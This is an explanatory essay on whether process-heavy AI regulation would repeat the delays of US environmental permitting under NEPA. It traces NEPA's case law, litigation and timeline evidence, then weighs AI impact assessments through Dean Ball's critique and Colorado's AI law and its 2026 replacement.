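# Would process-heavy AI regulation repeat the delays of environmental permitting?

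## What do NEPA, vetocracy and process-heavy AI regulation mean?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US law in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action before they take it. Its critics say this requirement became a way to delay projects. Some critics of AI regulation, including the policy writer Dean Ball, warn that laws requiring AI companies to write assessments or wait for approvals would also become a way to cause delays.

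NEPA can delay a railway for years, even though it doesn't prohibit anyone from building anything.

### What NEPA requires

NEPA governs decisions of the federal government. A road or a wind farm comes under it, as Zachary Liscow (2025) explains in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, when the project sits on federal land or water, needs a federal regulator's approval, or uses federal money. A warehouse that a company builds on its own land with its own money, and with no federal permit, falls outside the law. (It may still fall under a state one. Twenty states have their own versions, by the count in Rinehart's *A Decades-Old Environmental Law in Need of a Makeover* (2024).)

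The original act ran to five pages, and most of its effect comes from one clause. That clause requires the responsible official to write a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement must cover the action's effects, any unavoidable harms if it went ahead, the alternatives, the relation between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any resources the action would permanently use up.

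Agencies write such a statement for only some of their actions. Five decades of court rulings and agency practice have produced three levels of review.

The lightest form of NEPA review is the categorical exclusion. An agency lists the kinds of action that do not normally affect the environment much, such as paying federal employees or closing a road because of fire danger, and anything on the list skips detailed study. Rinehart cites a 2014 estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that about 95 percent of NEPA analyses are categorical exclusions.

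When the agency does not know how large the effects will be, it writes a shorter study called an environmental assessment. The agency then either issues a "finding of no significant impact", which lets the project proceed, or concludes that significant effects are likely and moves up to the third level.

That level is the environmental impact statement, the full study of a project, its alternatives and its likely effects. As Rinehart described it in 2024, the agency announces the study in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), publishes a draft, takes public comments for at least 45 days, and answers them in a final version. It then waits 30 days and issues a record of its decision. The Trump administration has since significantly changed NEPA procedures, as Saren (2025) notes in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, so these steps describe how the system long worked and may not match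 a given agency's process today.

Impact statements are rare. Agencies finished an average of 142 a year between 2010 and 2018, by Liscow's figures, compared with roughly 9,300 environmental assessments a year over a similar period. But the statements cover the largest projects and take about four years on average, which is why nearly all the argument about NEPA is about them.

### A duty to look, and nothing more

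NEPA lets an agency go ahead with a project even if the environmental study predicts severe damage. Lawyers usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) for this rule.

In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service had to write an impact statement before it could issue a permit. The statement ran to almost 150 pages, plus twelve appendices, and compared five levels of development. Much of the dispute was about the valley's herd of more than 30,000 mule deer, which the state's game department believed could shrink by over half. The Forest Service put the possible loss at 15 percent and expected it to come mainly from building on nearby private land, which the agency does not control. The statement listed steps the county might take,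 such as rezoning the deer's winter range, but contained no finished plan. The Forest Service decided to allow a resort with 16 lifts.

Four organisations appealed within the Forest Service, lost, and went to court. A federal appeals court agreed with them. It ruled that NEPA requires agencies to act against the harms they find, so the study needed a complete plan for reducing the damage. The court also required a "worst case analysis" if the Forest Service could not get good enough information about the herd.

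The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, writing that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency must discuss in reasonable detail how it could reduce the harm, but NEPA does not require it to adopt any of those measures. The Forest Service would not have violated NEPA if it had followed the procedure and then decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire deer herd.

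The Court repeated the point in 2025, calling NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in an opinion that the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces in part. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah, and SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the Court decided it 8–0.

A procedural duty requires certain steps, whatever comes of them, while a substantive standard requires a certain result. For example, one rule could require a restaurant cook to write down the fridge's temperature twice a day, and another could require the fridge to stay below 5°C. A cook who records 12°C every morning and evening obeys the first rule but breaks the second, and customers can still get sick. If the cook keeps the fridge cold but never fills in the log, the food is fine but the cook has broken the first rule.

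US environmental law has both rules about outcomes and rules about process. The Robertson opinion contrasts NEPA, which requires agencies to study and document the environmental effects of their actions, with the Endangered Species Act, which requires them to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of an endangered species.

The Court thought NEPA's procedures were almost certain to affect what agencies decide, because officials who must examine a harm in detail and publish what they find will come under pressure to do something about it. Much of the case for AI impact assessments depends on the same assumption.

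### How opponents get into court

NEPA gives a project's opponents no right to sue. The writer Philip Howard, quoted in Reason's *Environmental Law*, complains that the act "nowhere suggests a judicial role in enforcing its provisions". In the Utah railway case, the Supreme Court remarked that Congress may not have intended courts to review NEPA documents, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*. The one route to court that Congress added in 2023 is for project applicants, who can ask a judge to set a deadline when the agency runs late.

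Opponents sue anyway, under a different statute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is a general law governing how federal agencies must act. It lets courts review whether an agency acted lawfully (judicial review) and requires them to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful.

This test favours the agency when a court reviews an ordinary decision. A judge who would have decided differently must still let the decision stand if it rests on a plausible reading of the evidence. Rinehart quotes the economist Eli Dourado, who explains that under NEPA a court can also ask whether the impact statement is arbitrary, because the statement is a required part of the procedure. A judge might have no objection to a permit and still find that the study behind it left out something it should have considered. Dourado says the court then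 usually cancels the decision and orders the agency to fix the document.

A typical suit starts after the agency has finished its review. The opponent shows standing, which means that the alleged failure could harm an interest the law aims to protect. The opponent then argues that the review was not thorough enough, and commonly asks the court to stop construction while the case runs. If the opponent wins, the agency can fix the review and approve the same project again, so the ruling delays the project but does not ban it. If the delay is long enough, the sponsor may give up.

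The 2025 railway decision made such suits harder to win. It requires courts to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and according to Perkins Coie, an approval no longer has to lapse while the agency fixes a faulty study.

Congress is also rewriting the rules. On 1 December 2026 the House passed the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, which amends NEPA, and Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) announced that it would go to President Trump for signature. The bill that senators introduced in September has a section on judicial review under NEPA. A summary of later changes by Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees describes a rule that limits standing to sue to those who took part in the public comment period. The rule would not apply to projects whose comment periods came before the law.

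### Vetocracy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word "vetocracy" for a problem much wider than environmental law. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions*, a 2013 essay in The American Interest, he used it for the way American checks and balances make it extremely hard to reach collective decisions based on electoral majorities. *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure*, his 2016 essay in the same magazine, describes vetocracy as "rule by veto", in which a great many players can stop the government from doing things and few mechanisms exist to force them to agree.

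At the national level, veto players include the president, the Senate, the courts and the states. Infrastructure projects face a local version of vetocracy, and Fukuyama names NEPA's reporting requirements as its primary mechanism.

The word "veto" fits a little awkwardly with Robertson, because no plaintiff suing under NEPA can forbid the ski resort, as a veto in the strict sense would allow. Fukuyama writes that affected parties have an "effective veto". They can stop a project by adding enough years and cost, even though they have no power to prohibit it.

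In AEI's *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, Rinehart objects that Fukuyama applies the word "vetocracy" too narrowly. Rinehart extends it to single agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. This wider usage gives one name to two situations that call for different remedies, though the complaint about slow agencies may well be fair.

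A drug company seeking FDA approval has to satisfy only one agency. It knows whom to persuade, and Congress knows whom to blame if the agency is too slow or too strict. The Port of Oakland, one of Fukuyama's examples, had to satisfy many parties when it wanted to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. It needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, two federal wildlife agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and their California counterparts, and then opponents challenged one plan after another in court. Satisfying one party did not bind the others. If ten parties act independently and each blocks one project in ten, only about a third of projects get past all of them, even though no single party looks obstructive.

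Unlike NEPA plaintiffs, a lone regulator can refuse permission on the merits and keep refusing. Even so, Fukuyama treats concentrated authority as closer to a remedy for vetocracy than a cause of it. His 2016 example is Germany, where a single authority typically has around six months to review a project and then grants or denies the whole application. Few people can challenge the result, and they have one month to do it. By that usage, an AI licensing agency would not be a vetocracy just because it could say no, though it might fail in other ways, by being slow, timid or too friendly with the companies it licenses.

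### Three kinds of AI rule

Process-heavy regulation means rules that mainly require steps and documents: assessments, consultations, approvals. People who worry about a NEPA for AI have several quite different laws and proposals in mind, and most of them belong to one of these kinds:

- An AI impact assessment is a written study of the harms an AI system might cause and of how its developer or user will reduce them. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required such studies from companies that use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans.
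- Pre-deployment approval bars a developer from releasing a model until a public body, or a body it authorises, gives permission. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime of this sort, with an independent oversight body, for sophisticated general-purpose models.
- A transparency law makes developers publish their safety plans and report incidents, but they can release a model without asking anyone. California's SB 53, from 2025, places these duties on large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which the law defines by the computing power that went into training them.

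Of these AI rules, impact assessments are the most like NEPA, because they require someone to study the harm but do not require the study to change the outcome. However, NEPA puts the duty on government agencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act applies only to agencies. When a private company writes the assessment, an outsider who finds it shoddy cannot use that act to sue the company. The outsider needs a private right of action, a provision that lets private parties as well as the government sue over a violation. Legislators can choose whether to include one.

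Transparency laws are also mostly procedural, and they include no approval step that anyone could use to block a release. Pre-deployment approval could be procedural or substantive. A regulator that only checks whether the developer has run the required tests and filed the required reports is enforcing a procedural duty, although the developer can't release the model until it passes that check. A regulator that asks whether the model exceeds a fixed level of risk is applying a substantive standard, and it needs a way to measure that risk. For many of the harms that people fear from frontier models, there is no agreed measure yet.

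## How did environmental review come to cause delay?

One of the first environmental impact statements, for a road from the Yukon River to the north slope of Alaska, was eight typewritten pages long. Another, on dredging in the Great Lakes, was three pages long. Dreyfus and Ingram (1985) call these early statements perfunctory in *The National Environmental Policy Act*. State highway departments drafted 423 more in the summer of 1971, most of them under 15 pages, according to Bennon and Wilson (2023) in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*.

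The average environmental impact statement is now around 1,700 pages long with appendices, according to Liscow. Before 2023, Congress changed little in the clause that requires these statements. They grew mostly because of how courts interpreted the clause, and how agencies and project opponents acted once they could predict those interpretations.

### What the drafters expected

Daniel Dreyfus, one of the two Senate aides who drafted the clause, described a change made late in the bargaining in an essay he wrote with the political scientist Helen Ingram about six years after the act passed. The Senate's version had required an official to make a formal "finding" that the agency had studied the environmental effects and that national policy justified any unavoidable harm. Senator Edmund Muskie objected that agencies that pollute, or license others to pollute, would be policing themselves.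 The compromise instead required the official to write a "detailed statement", consult environmental agencies and make the result public. Dreyfus and Ingram think this weakened the official's own duty to weigh the harm and left more of the enforcement to outsiders, including the courts.

So Philip Howard's complaint that NEPA gives judges no role is right about the text but wrong about the drafters' plans. Dreyfus recalls that they wanted the threat of lawsuits to stop agencies from understating harm. (This is one participant's memory. The congressional debates never mentioned court review of the studies, as Bennon and Wilson note, and other members may have expected none.)

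The drafters did not expect so many lawsuits or such long documents. They had modelled the process on a 90-day review of federal water projects and gave agencies no extra money to carry it out. Then the Ford Foundation and other donors began funding environmental law firms, which could afford to bring hundreds of cases, some about purely local matters.

### Calvert Cliffs and the licensing halt

The first major court ruling on NEPA concerned two nuclear reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed nuclear plants, had authorised their construction in June 1969, six months before NEPA took effect. Some local scientists feared that waste heat and radioactive tritium would harm the bay. Two expert reviews, one for the governor and one by the Maryland Academy of Sciences, concluded that serious harm was unlikely.

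Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history of US nuclear regulation, describes how the case reached court anyway. The Commission worried about power shortages and wanted NEPA to slow licensing as little as possible. Its rules of December 1970 relied on other agencies' standards for most environmental harms and barred NEPA objections in licensing cases whose hearing notices had appeared before 4 March 1971. The Commission also refused to pause work on plants that already had permits. Three environmental groups sued.

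In July 1971 a federal appeals court rejected the Commission's arguments. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's "crabbed interpretation of NEPA makes a mockery of the Act". The Commission itself now had to weigh the environmental harm from each plant, even if the plant was half built. The ruling was about procedure, and the judges did not decide whether the reactors would damage the bay.

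It's less clear how long licensing stopped. Eli Dourado writes in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA* that the Commission halted all nuclear licensing for 18 months to comply. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, says the halt lasted 17 months and ended in May 1972. But the ruling came ten months before that date, so it can explain at most the last ten months of a 17-month halt, which must have begun around the end of 1970, before the court had heard arguments.

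Even so, the Commission had a real backlog. It reported that it had 97 reactor units waiting at the start of 1972 and had issued no construction permit or full-power licence for about a year. It named its new environmental duties as a principal cause. Because the ruling also applied to plants already under way, the staff had to start about 60 environmental reviews at once.

Walker partly blames the Commission. The Army Corps of Engineers had accepted NEPA much more willingly, and Walker thinks the Commission would have suffered less disruption if it had done the same. Delays shrank as the staff caught up. The Commission and its contractors had first expected the environmental work to add two years to each project, but the Commission's report on 1973 put the average review for a construction permit at less than ten months. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975 and still runs.

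Highways ran into a similar problem a few years later, when the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that the responsible federal agency had to write an impact statement itself rather than leave it to a state. In response, the Federal Highway Administration halted almost all federally funded road projects in the circuit's three states, and Congress amended NEPA in 1975 to deal with the problem. By then any agency could see that a paperwork mistake might hold up a whole programme.

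### Why agencies wrote longer statements

Agencies eventually got their procedures right, and opponents began challenging the contents of environmental impact statements instead. Courts give these what lawyers call a "hard look", and can overturn a decision over a single omission. Liscow adds that judges are often willing to consider objections that nobody raised before the lawsuit. An agency therefore can't be sure which omission will matter in court.

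Suppose an agency is deciding whether to add a study of bats to its review of a wind farm. If it leaves the study out and a judge thinks bats were important, the judge may overturn the whole decision. If it adds the study, the wind company pays for it, because agencies make private applicants cover the cost of the review, as Dourado points out. The agency therefore has good reason to add the study even if nobody expects it to change anything. Brian Potter, in an essay discussed in Forest Policy Pub's *Brian Potter's "How NEPA Works"* (2022), also describes how the threat of lawsuits encourages agencies to do more research, whatever its merits.

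Adding material to a study can also give plaintiffs new grounds to sue. In 1994 President Clinton ordered agencies to pursue environmental justice, and the order stated that nobody could enforce it in court. Agencies responded by discussing environmental justice in their NEPA documents. Courts then held that they could review those passages like any other part of the study, and some plaintiffs won because the discussion was cursory or arbitrary.

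Environmental assessments, the shorter studies, grew in the same way. Regulations in 1978 required an agency to write one before it could find that a project had no significant impact. In 1991 a court blocked a shipment plan for spent nuclear fuel until the Department of Energy fixed its assessment. Dourado reports that assessments now run to hundreds of pages and often take up to two years. Some applicants accept costly conditions to avoid moving up to a full statement. SpaceX agreed to more than 75 measures, including giving $5,000 a year to a programme that lends out fishing tackle, to keep its Texas launch site at the lower level of review.

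Liscow cites an estimate by E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, that about 90 percent of the detail in impact statements is there for judges. Elliott was well placed to know, but this is one lawyer's estimate, not a count. The page totals are also hard to compare over time, because agencies wrote far more statements in the late 1970s, when the average was around 400 pages. Some of the growth since then may come from agencies saving full statements for larger and more complicated projects.

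### Why a losing lawsuit can still pay

Opponents who want to stop a project benefit from every month of delay, because prices rise and governments change in the meantime. By Liscow's figures, a lawsuit that fails on every point still takes a median of 18 months, and one that succeeds on a single point takes 2.5 years, not counting appeals or the review itself.

Dreyfus and Ingram write that militant environmental groups used the first NEPA suits as "one more delaying action" in fights they had already lost.

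Sponsors may also pay to avoid a fight. When the government built Interstate 696 through suburban Detroit, it covered parts of the highway with large, expensive plazas to placate local activists. Liscow thinks cash payments and a footbridge might have satisfied them for much less. But settling with one opponent gives sponsors little security, because another can still sue.

The most direct evidence on agencies' record in court comes from Nikki Chiappa and colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours permitting reform. They reviewed appeals court cases in 2024 and concluded that most took years and ended in a win for the agency. They put the average delay at 3.9 years.

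Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, object that Chiappa's team looked only at appeals and didn't check whether a judge had actually stopped the work. Their best example is the Dakota Access oil pipeline. After ruling that the Army Corps had violated NEPA, a court cancelled an easement the pipeline needed, but oil kept flowing while the Corps wrote a new environmental impact statement. The same objection applies to Liscow's medians, which measure how long lawsuits last. We can't tell from the length of a lawsuit whether the company kept building or waited, as it might if its lenders were nervous, even without a court order to stop.

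A high win rate for agencies is also hard to interpret. It could mean that many suits are weak and serve mainly to delay, or equally that agencies have spent so long preparing their documents that few faults remain.

### How long reviews take and how often opponents sue

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, keeps the main record of how long environmental impact statements take. Across 1,276 statements from 2010 to 2018, the average time from the opening notice to the final decision was 4.5 years, and the median was 3.5 years (Council on Environmental Quality, 2020).

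Liscow's *Getting Infrastructure Built* (2025) puts the average environmental review in 2022 at 4.2 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Re-interpreting US Law for Environmental Permitting* (2025). The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.8 years for the same year. Both can be right, because a few very slow reviews pull up the average. If five reviews take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 years, the average is four years and the median is two. The real data follow a roughly similar pattern. Of 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, agencies completed 542 within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The median is the better guide to an ordinary project, but a company deciding where to invest will also care about the risk of a very slow review.

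The median review time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, counting from the opening notice to the final statement.

These figures may understate delays because they cover only finished statements, leaving out ongoing reviews and projects whose sponsors gave up partway. They may also overstate the delay caused by review, because they include time when an applicant has lost funding or is redesigning the project. Agencies have not consistently tracked such pauses, and the Council did not try to identify what caused delays.

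Only about 1 percent of the federal actions that NEPA covers need a full environmental impact statement, so not every federal decision takes four years. But that figure is a poor guide to what happens to large projects, because the other 99 percent includes such things as routine personnel decisions.

The same problem of what to count explains why researchers give such different figures for lawsuits:

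| Who counted | What they counted | Share that opponents took to court |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race, cited by Adelman and colleagues | All NEPA decisions | About 1 in 450 |
| Adelman and colleagues | Large wind projects, 2010–2021 | About 3% |
| Adelman and colleagues | Large solar projects, 2010–2021 | Under 1% |
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large transport and energy projects with full statements, 2010–2018 | 28% |
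| Bennon and Wilson | The solar projects among those 355 | Nearly two-thirds |

Adelman's team counted every large wind and solar project, most of which are on private land and need no federal review, while Bennon and Wilson counted only projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. A solar developer on private land in Texas can reasonably ignore the risk of a NEPA suit, but one who needs a full statement to build in the California desert should expect to be sued.

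Bennon and Wilson found that 89 percent of the preconstruction lawsuits they studied included a NEPA claim. Their study shows which projects attract lawsuits, but not whether the lawsuits caused what happened to those projects afterwards. Energy projects had more suits and cancellations than transport projects, but also shorter reviews and a higher completion rate. Private money may explain much of this, since private investors drop weak projects sooner and push harder on strong ones. Because every project in the sample had finished its environmental impact statement, the study leaves out any that were abandoned earlier.

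### Is NEPA the main cause?

Adelman and colleagues argue that it usually isn't, at least for renewable energy. They cite a survey in which wind and solar developers blamed environmental regulation for delays or cancellations in fewer than 15 percent of projects. Local boards and state courts are often the bigger obstacle, because neighbours who dislike the look of a wind farm can get a faster and friendlier hearing there. (Two of the four authors had worked on several of the cases they discuss while at the Justice Department, which defends federal agencies in court.)

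Much of this evidence shows that NEPA doesn't apply to most wind and solar projects. This weakens the argument that repealing NEPA would greatly speed up clean energy development, but it doesn't show how much delay the law causes where it does apply.

Their stronger argument comes from comparing offices that work under the same law. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, took an average of 228 days to process a permit for an oil or gas well in 2012. Its offices in Buffalo, Wyoming, and Miles City, Montana, took over 300 days. Five offices took under 100, and Anchorage took 37. An inspector general attributed the differences to staff shortages, poor data management and weak oversight. A study of 16 years of Forest Service decisions had a similar result: the fastest quarter of full impact statements took less time than the slowest quarter of environmental assessments, which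 are meant to be lighter.

This is good evidence that staffing and management matter a great deal. The law could still be a cause, because an open-ended legal duty is the kind of work that overwhelms an understaffed office. The comparisons also don't show how fast any of these offices would have been without NEPA.

NEPA can also be blamed for delays caused by other laws. Agencies often use the NEPA process to coordinate their duties under laws on wetlands, endangered species and historic sites, so a delay under any of those laws shows up as a slow NEPA review. Dourado thinks NEPA's defenders overstate this, since many federal actions get no serious NEPA review and still comply with the other laws without trouble.

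American public agencies also have little capacity to plan projects. When Boston began extending its Green Line, its transit agency had four to six full-time employees managing the largest project in its history, according to research from Liscow quoted by Conversable Economist. Researchers linked the shortage to poor design choices and high costs, which faster environmental review would not have fixed.

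Environmental reviews also have benefits to weigh against any delay. Adelman's team cites a study of oil and gas wells that Congress had excused from fuller review. Those wells did significantly more environmental damage, partly because piecemeal approval led to wasteful layouts of roads and drilling sites. The developers of the NEXUS gas pipeline consulted residents early under an alternative federal process and made 239 changes to the 250-mile route. Liscow notes that after NEPA passed, governments became much less likely to build inner-city highways along damaging routes they had already planned, though other changes in that period may explain this. These cases suggest that the studies have some value, but they don't show that the pages added later to survive lawsuits did any good.

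Both sides have little data. The government has no comprehensive figures on how long the shorter reviews take. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends NEPA, cites a 2011 congressional research report that found little data to show that NEPA plays a significant part in delays. Critics argue, in the Institute for Progress' *How NEPA will tax clean energy*, that the greatest harm comes from projects nobody proposed, which leave no record. Without that record, there is no basis for estimating that the harm is large or that it is zero.

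The evidence indicates that NEPA can add years to large projects that need a full environmental impact statement and have determined opponents. The threat of a lawsuit also affects how agencies work, even when nobody sues. But NEPA does not delay most federal decisions, and it is often not the main cause when a project runs late.

### Six conditions that produce the pattern

Many laws require paperwork without causing delays like these. Six features of NEPA together explain the difference. None of the studies above isolated the effect of any one feature, so the evidence for each comes mostly from history and legal analysis.

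1. The trigger is broad. A permit for a private project counts as a federal action, and in 1974 an appeals court held that the word "major" in the statute sets no limit of its own. The law on this is clear. But most reviews are of the lightest kind, so a broad trigger explains why NEPA reaches so many projects better than it explains why any one of them takes years.

2. The duty to analyse is open-ended. No rule tells an agency when it has studied enough. This condition has the best support, because statements grew from a few pages to well over a thousand while the statutory duty stayed nearly the same, and both critics and one of the law's own drafters blame litigation for much of the growth.

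3. No standard ends the argument. An agency can't point to a measured result, such as a pollution level below a fixed limit, and so prove that its review is adequate. That is settled law, but its effect on delay is an inference. Airports offer some support: the Federal Aviation Administration has a standard method for measuring and reducing noise, which is the main complaint, and Adelman's team reports that lawsuits rarely delay airport projects. A fixed standard can also block a project outright, as opponents of Tennessee's Tellico Dam showed when they used the Endangered Species Act to protect a small fish.

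4. No binding deadline applied until Congress set time limits in 2023. The support here is weak. Some offices were quick without a deadline, and median times had been falling since 2019, although softer limits in the 2020 regulations may have helped. Having no deadline lets a review drift, but something else has to slow it down.

5. Many people can bring a challenge. The early history supports this well, since the flood of cases followed the arrival of funded environmental lawyers. Liscow also cites a description of American rules on who may sue as "unusually broad" by international standards. The suits cluster around large and controversial projects, so this condition matters much more for them than for the ordinary run of federal decisions.

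6. A court can stop the project. This is the most disputed condition. The highway halt shows how much a ruling can hold up, while the Dakota Access case shows that judges sometimes let work continue after finding a violation, and the Supreme Court's 2025 railway decision makes that more likely. But an agency writing a statement doesn't know which kind of judge it will get, so even an occasional order to stop work gives it a reason to write more.

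## Would mandatory AI impact assessments follow the same course?

Supporters and opponents of AI impact assessments both cite NEPA. In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, which drew on environmental review to design a process for government agencies that want to use automated systems. In his 2024 essays, Dean Ball uses NEPA as a warning.

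Supporters and critics of mandatory assessments both think a written assessment gives outsiders a way to interfere with a decision. Supporters want that interference, at least when the decision is about who gets a job or a loan. Ball thinks it would delay software as it has delayed construction.

### The case for copying NEPA

*A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest argument for the model. It starts with people who can't find out what happened to them. German journalists tested a hiring system that scored applicants' personalities from video interviews and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores significantly. A rejected applicant would probably not know that software had scored the interview, or that the background could affect the score.

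Lawsuits rarely help such people, because US federal courts require proof of a concrete injury and the company holds most of the evidence. When a group of Black video creators sued YouTube over filters that restricted their videos, they cited a former Google researcher's complaints about biased filtering tools. The court rejected this evidence because it couldn't tell whether YouTube used the same tools. Companies also have a reason not to investigate, since they can be liable for ignoring harms they know about.

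Under NEPA, opponents of a pipeline can sue the agency that accepted the environmental study, which is easier than proving that the pipeline company has injured them. Metcalf and colleagues want to copy this approach for AI. The developer would write the assessment, a regulator would judge it, and the public could challenge the regulator's judgment in court. Without that last step, they argue, the regulator will come to depend on the developer to decide which harms count and how to measure them.

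They also count the environmental-justice lawsuits as a success. Those suits made NEPA studies longer, but they also got agencies to consider poor neighbourhoods that had long received more than their share of pollution. Critics of NEPA can accept all of this and still think the benefits did not justify the delays.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, whom Metcalf and colleagues quote, makes a more modest case for assessments that doesn't depend on lawsuits. He argues that an assessment gets the people who build a system "to think methodically" about its effects while it is still easy to change. Companies may comply imperfectly, but they have less reason to stay ignorant of those effects. Selbst also warns that companies' incentives can undermine a scheme that relies on their good faith.

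### Ball's warning

In *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2024), Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects first to the name. He argues that an "impact" is a blow, so the phrase assumes that whatever is being assessed will do damage. He writes that under NEPA, construction projects are in a sense presumed guilty and must prove their innocence, and that impact assessments would treat algorithms the same way.

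The claim that sponsors must prove their projects innocent is not quite right as a description of the law. Under the Supreme Court's *Robertson* decision, an agency can conclude that a project is harmful and approve it anyway. The claim better describes what a sponsor goes through while waiting for the study to be finished and then defended in court.

Ball's other objections are stronger. The 2024 bills covered a great many businesses. Ball argues that under a failed Connecticut bill, an electrician or plumber might have needed an assessment for any automated decision that affected who could get their services. Many of the proposals also treated any difference in outcomes between demographic groups as evidence of discrimination. Almost every way of making decisions produces some difference, so a business could never be sure it was complying. The proposals often focused on the algorithm alone,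 when the useful question is whether it discriminates more or less than the people who made the decision before.

Ball does see a case for assessments. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, also from 2024, he describes a bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. The obvious method is to train a model on the bank's old loan records. But those records may reflect past discrimination (until 1974 a bank could refuse a woman a loan if she had no male co-signer), and the model could learn to repeat it. The bank is already heavily regulated, and installing such a system takes a lot of time and money anyway, so a little more paperwork wouldn't hurt much and might catch the problem. Ball calls this reasoning "by no means wholly unsound".

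He thinks it fails for general-purpose models, and gives the example of a dentist with a small practice who asks a new model to help with invoices and routine forms. Within a minute, the model has filled in the forms and written software to automate the rest. It then builds a statistical model from the patient records and proposes new prices that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent.

The dentist now has to ask whether using this work could materially affect the cost or terms of dental care for some protected group. Ball thinks it would be hard to answer no, so the dentist must write an assessment. The assessment has to state the system's purpose and intended uses, but the dentist has little idea what the model can do and can't use it to find out until the assessment is written. The dentist could ask the model to write the assessment, but that use might need an assessment too.

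A reader commented on the essay that it would be "totally crazy" to change a business this much without understanding how the system works or whether it is trustworthy. The reader granted that an impact assessment might be a bad check, but thought having no required check was also bad.

This reply is convincing about the prices but much less so about the invoices. If the pricing model is wrong, patients could pay too much or go without treatment, and a page or two on what data it uses is a small requirement. But an assessment of discrimination might miss the errors a dentist should worry about most, such as a bug in the billing software.

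### Would the dentist have needed one?

Ball took his legal language from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the only bill of this kind that had passed. The signed text is more lenient toward the dentist than he suggests.

The act called a system "high-risk" only if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision that significantly affected someone's access to things like health care, housing or work, or the cost or terms of those things. It excluded systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", which probably included filling in forms. Systems that set prices for those things could still be high-risk, because the act expressly mentioned cost.

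It also exempted businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees from writing assessments if they met several conditions, including not training the system on their own data. A dentist who used a pricing model trained on the practice's patient records would probably lose that exemption.

The Catch-22 is also weaker than it looks. The duty fell on businesses that "deploy" a high-risk system, which the act defines as using one, so a dentist could first try the model on made-up records. The assessment had to contain only what the business reasonably knew or could find out, and no official had to approve it.

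Still, it took four paragraphs to work out whether one dentist needs to write a document, and the answer is still only probable. A real dentist would pay a lawyer or leave the pricing model alone. That supports Ball's broader prediction that such laws would discourage people from using AI. In larger companies, he expects managers to centralise decisions about AI, committees to veto experiments, and everyone to stick with outdated plans because new ones require more paperwork.

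In all of these predictions, the harm comes from businesses holding themselves back, not from lawsuits or agency delays. It could be just as large as the harm from NEPA's delays, but limits on lawsuits or deadlines for officials would do little to reduce it.

### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 205 in May 2024, despite reservations, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It required developers and business users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Business users also had to complete an impact assessment, repeat it every year, and write a new one within 90 days of any substantial modification. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

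A Colorado task force spent months on possible amendments to the state's AI law, and its January 2025 report described "firm disagreement" over what "substantial factor" should mean, according to Ball (2025) in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that attempts to amend the law in the 2025 session failed. The legislature later moved the start date to 30 June 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes.

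On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Four days later, senators introduced a replacement. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than two weeks after its introduction.

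The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. What remains mostly requires notices and explanations. Under *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a business must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable.

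The dentist benefits from the change. The new law excludes tools that people use only to draft or organise information for human review. The pricing model might still be covered if it made care much harder for some patients to get, but then the dentist would have to give those patients a notice and an explanation instead of carrying out an impact assessment.

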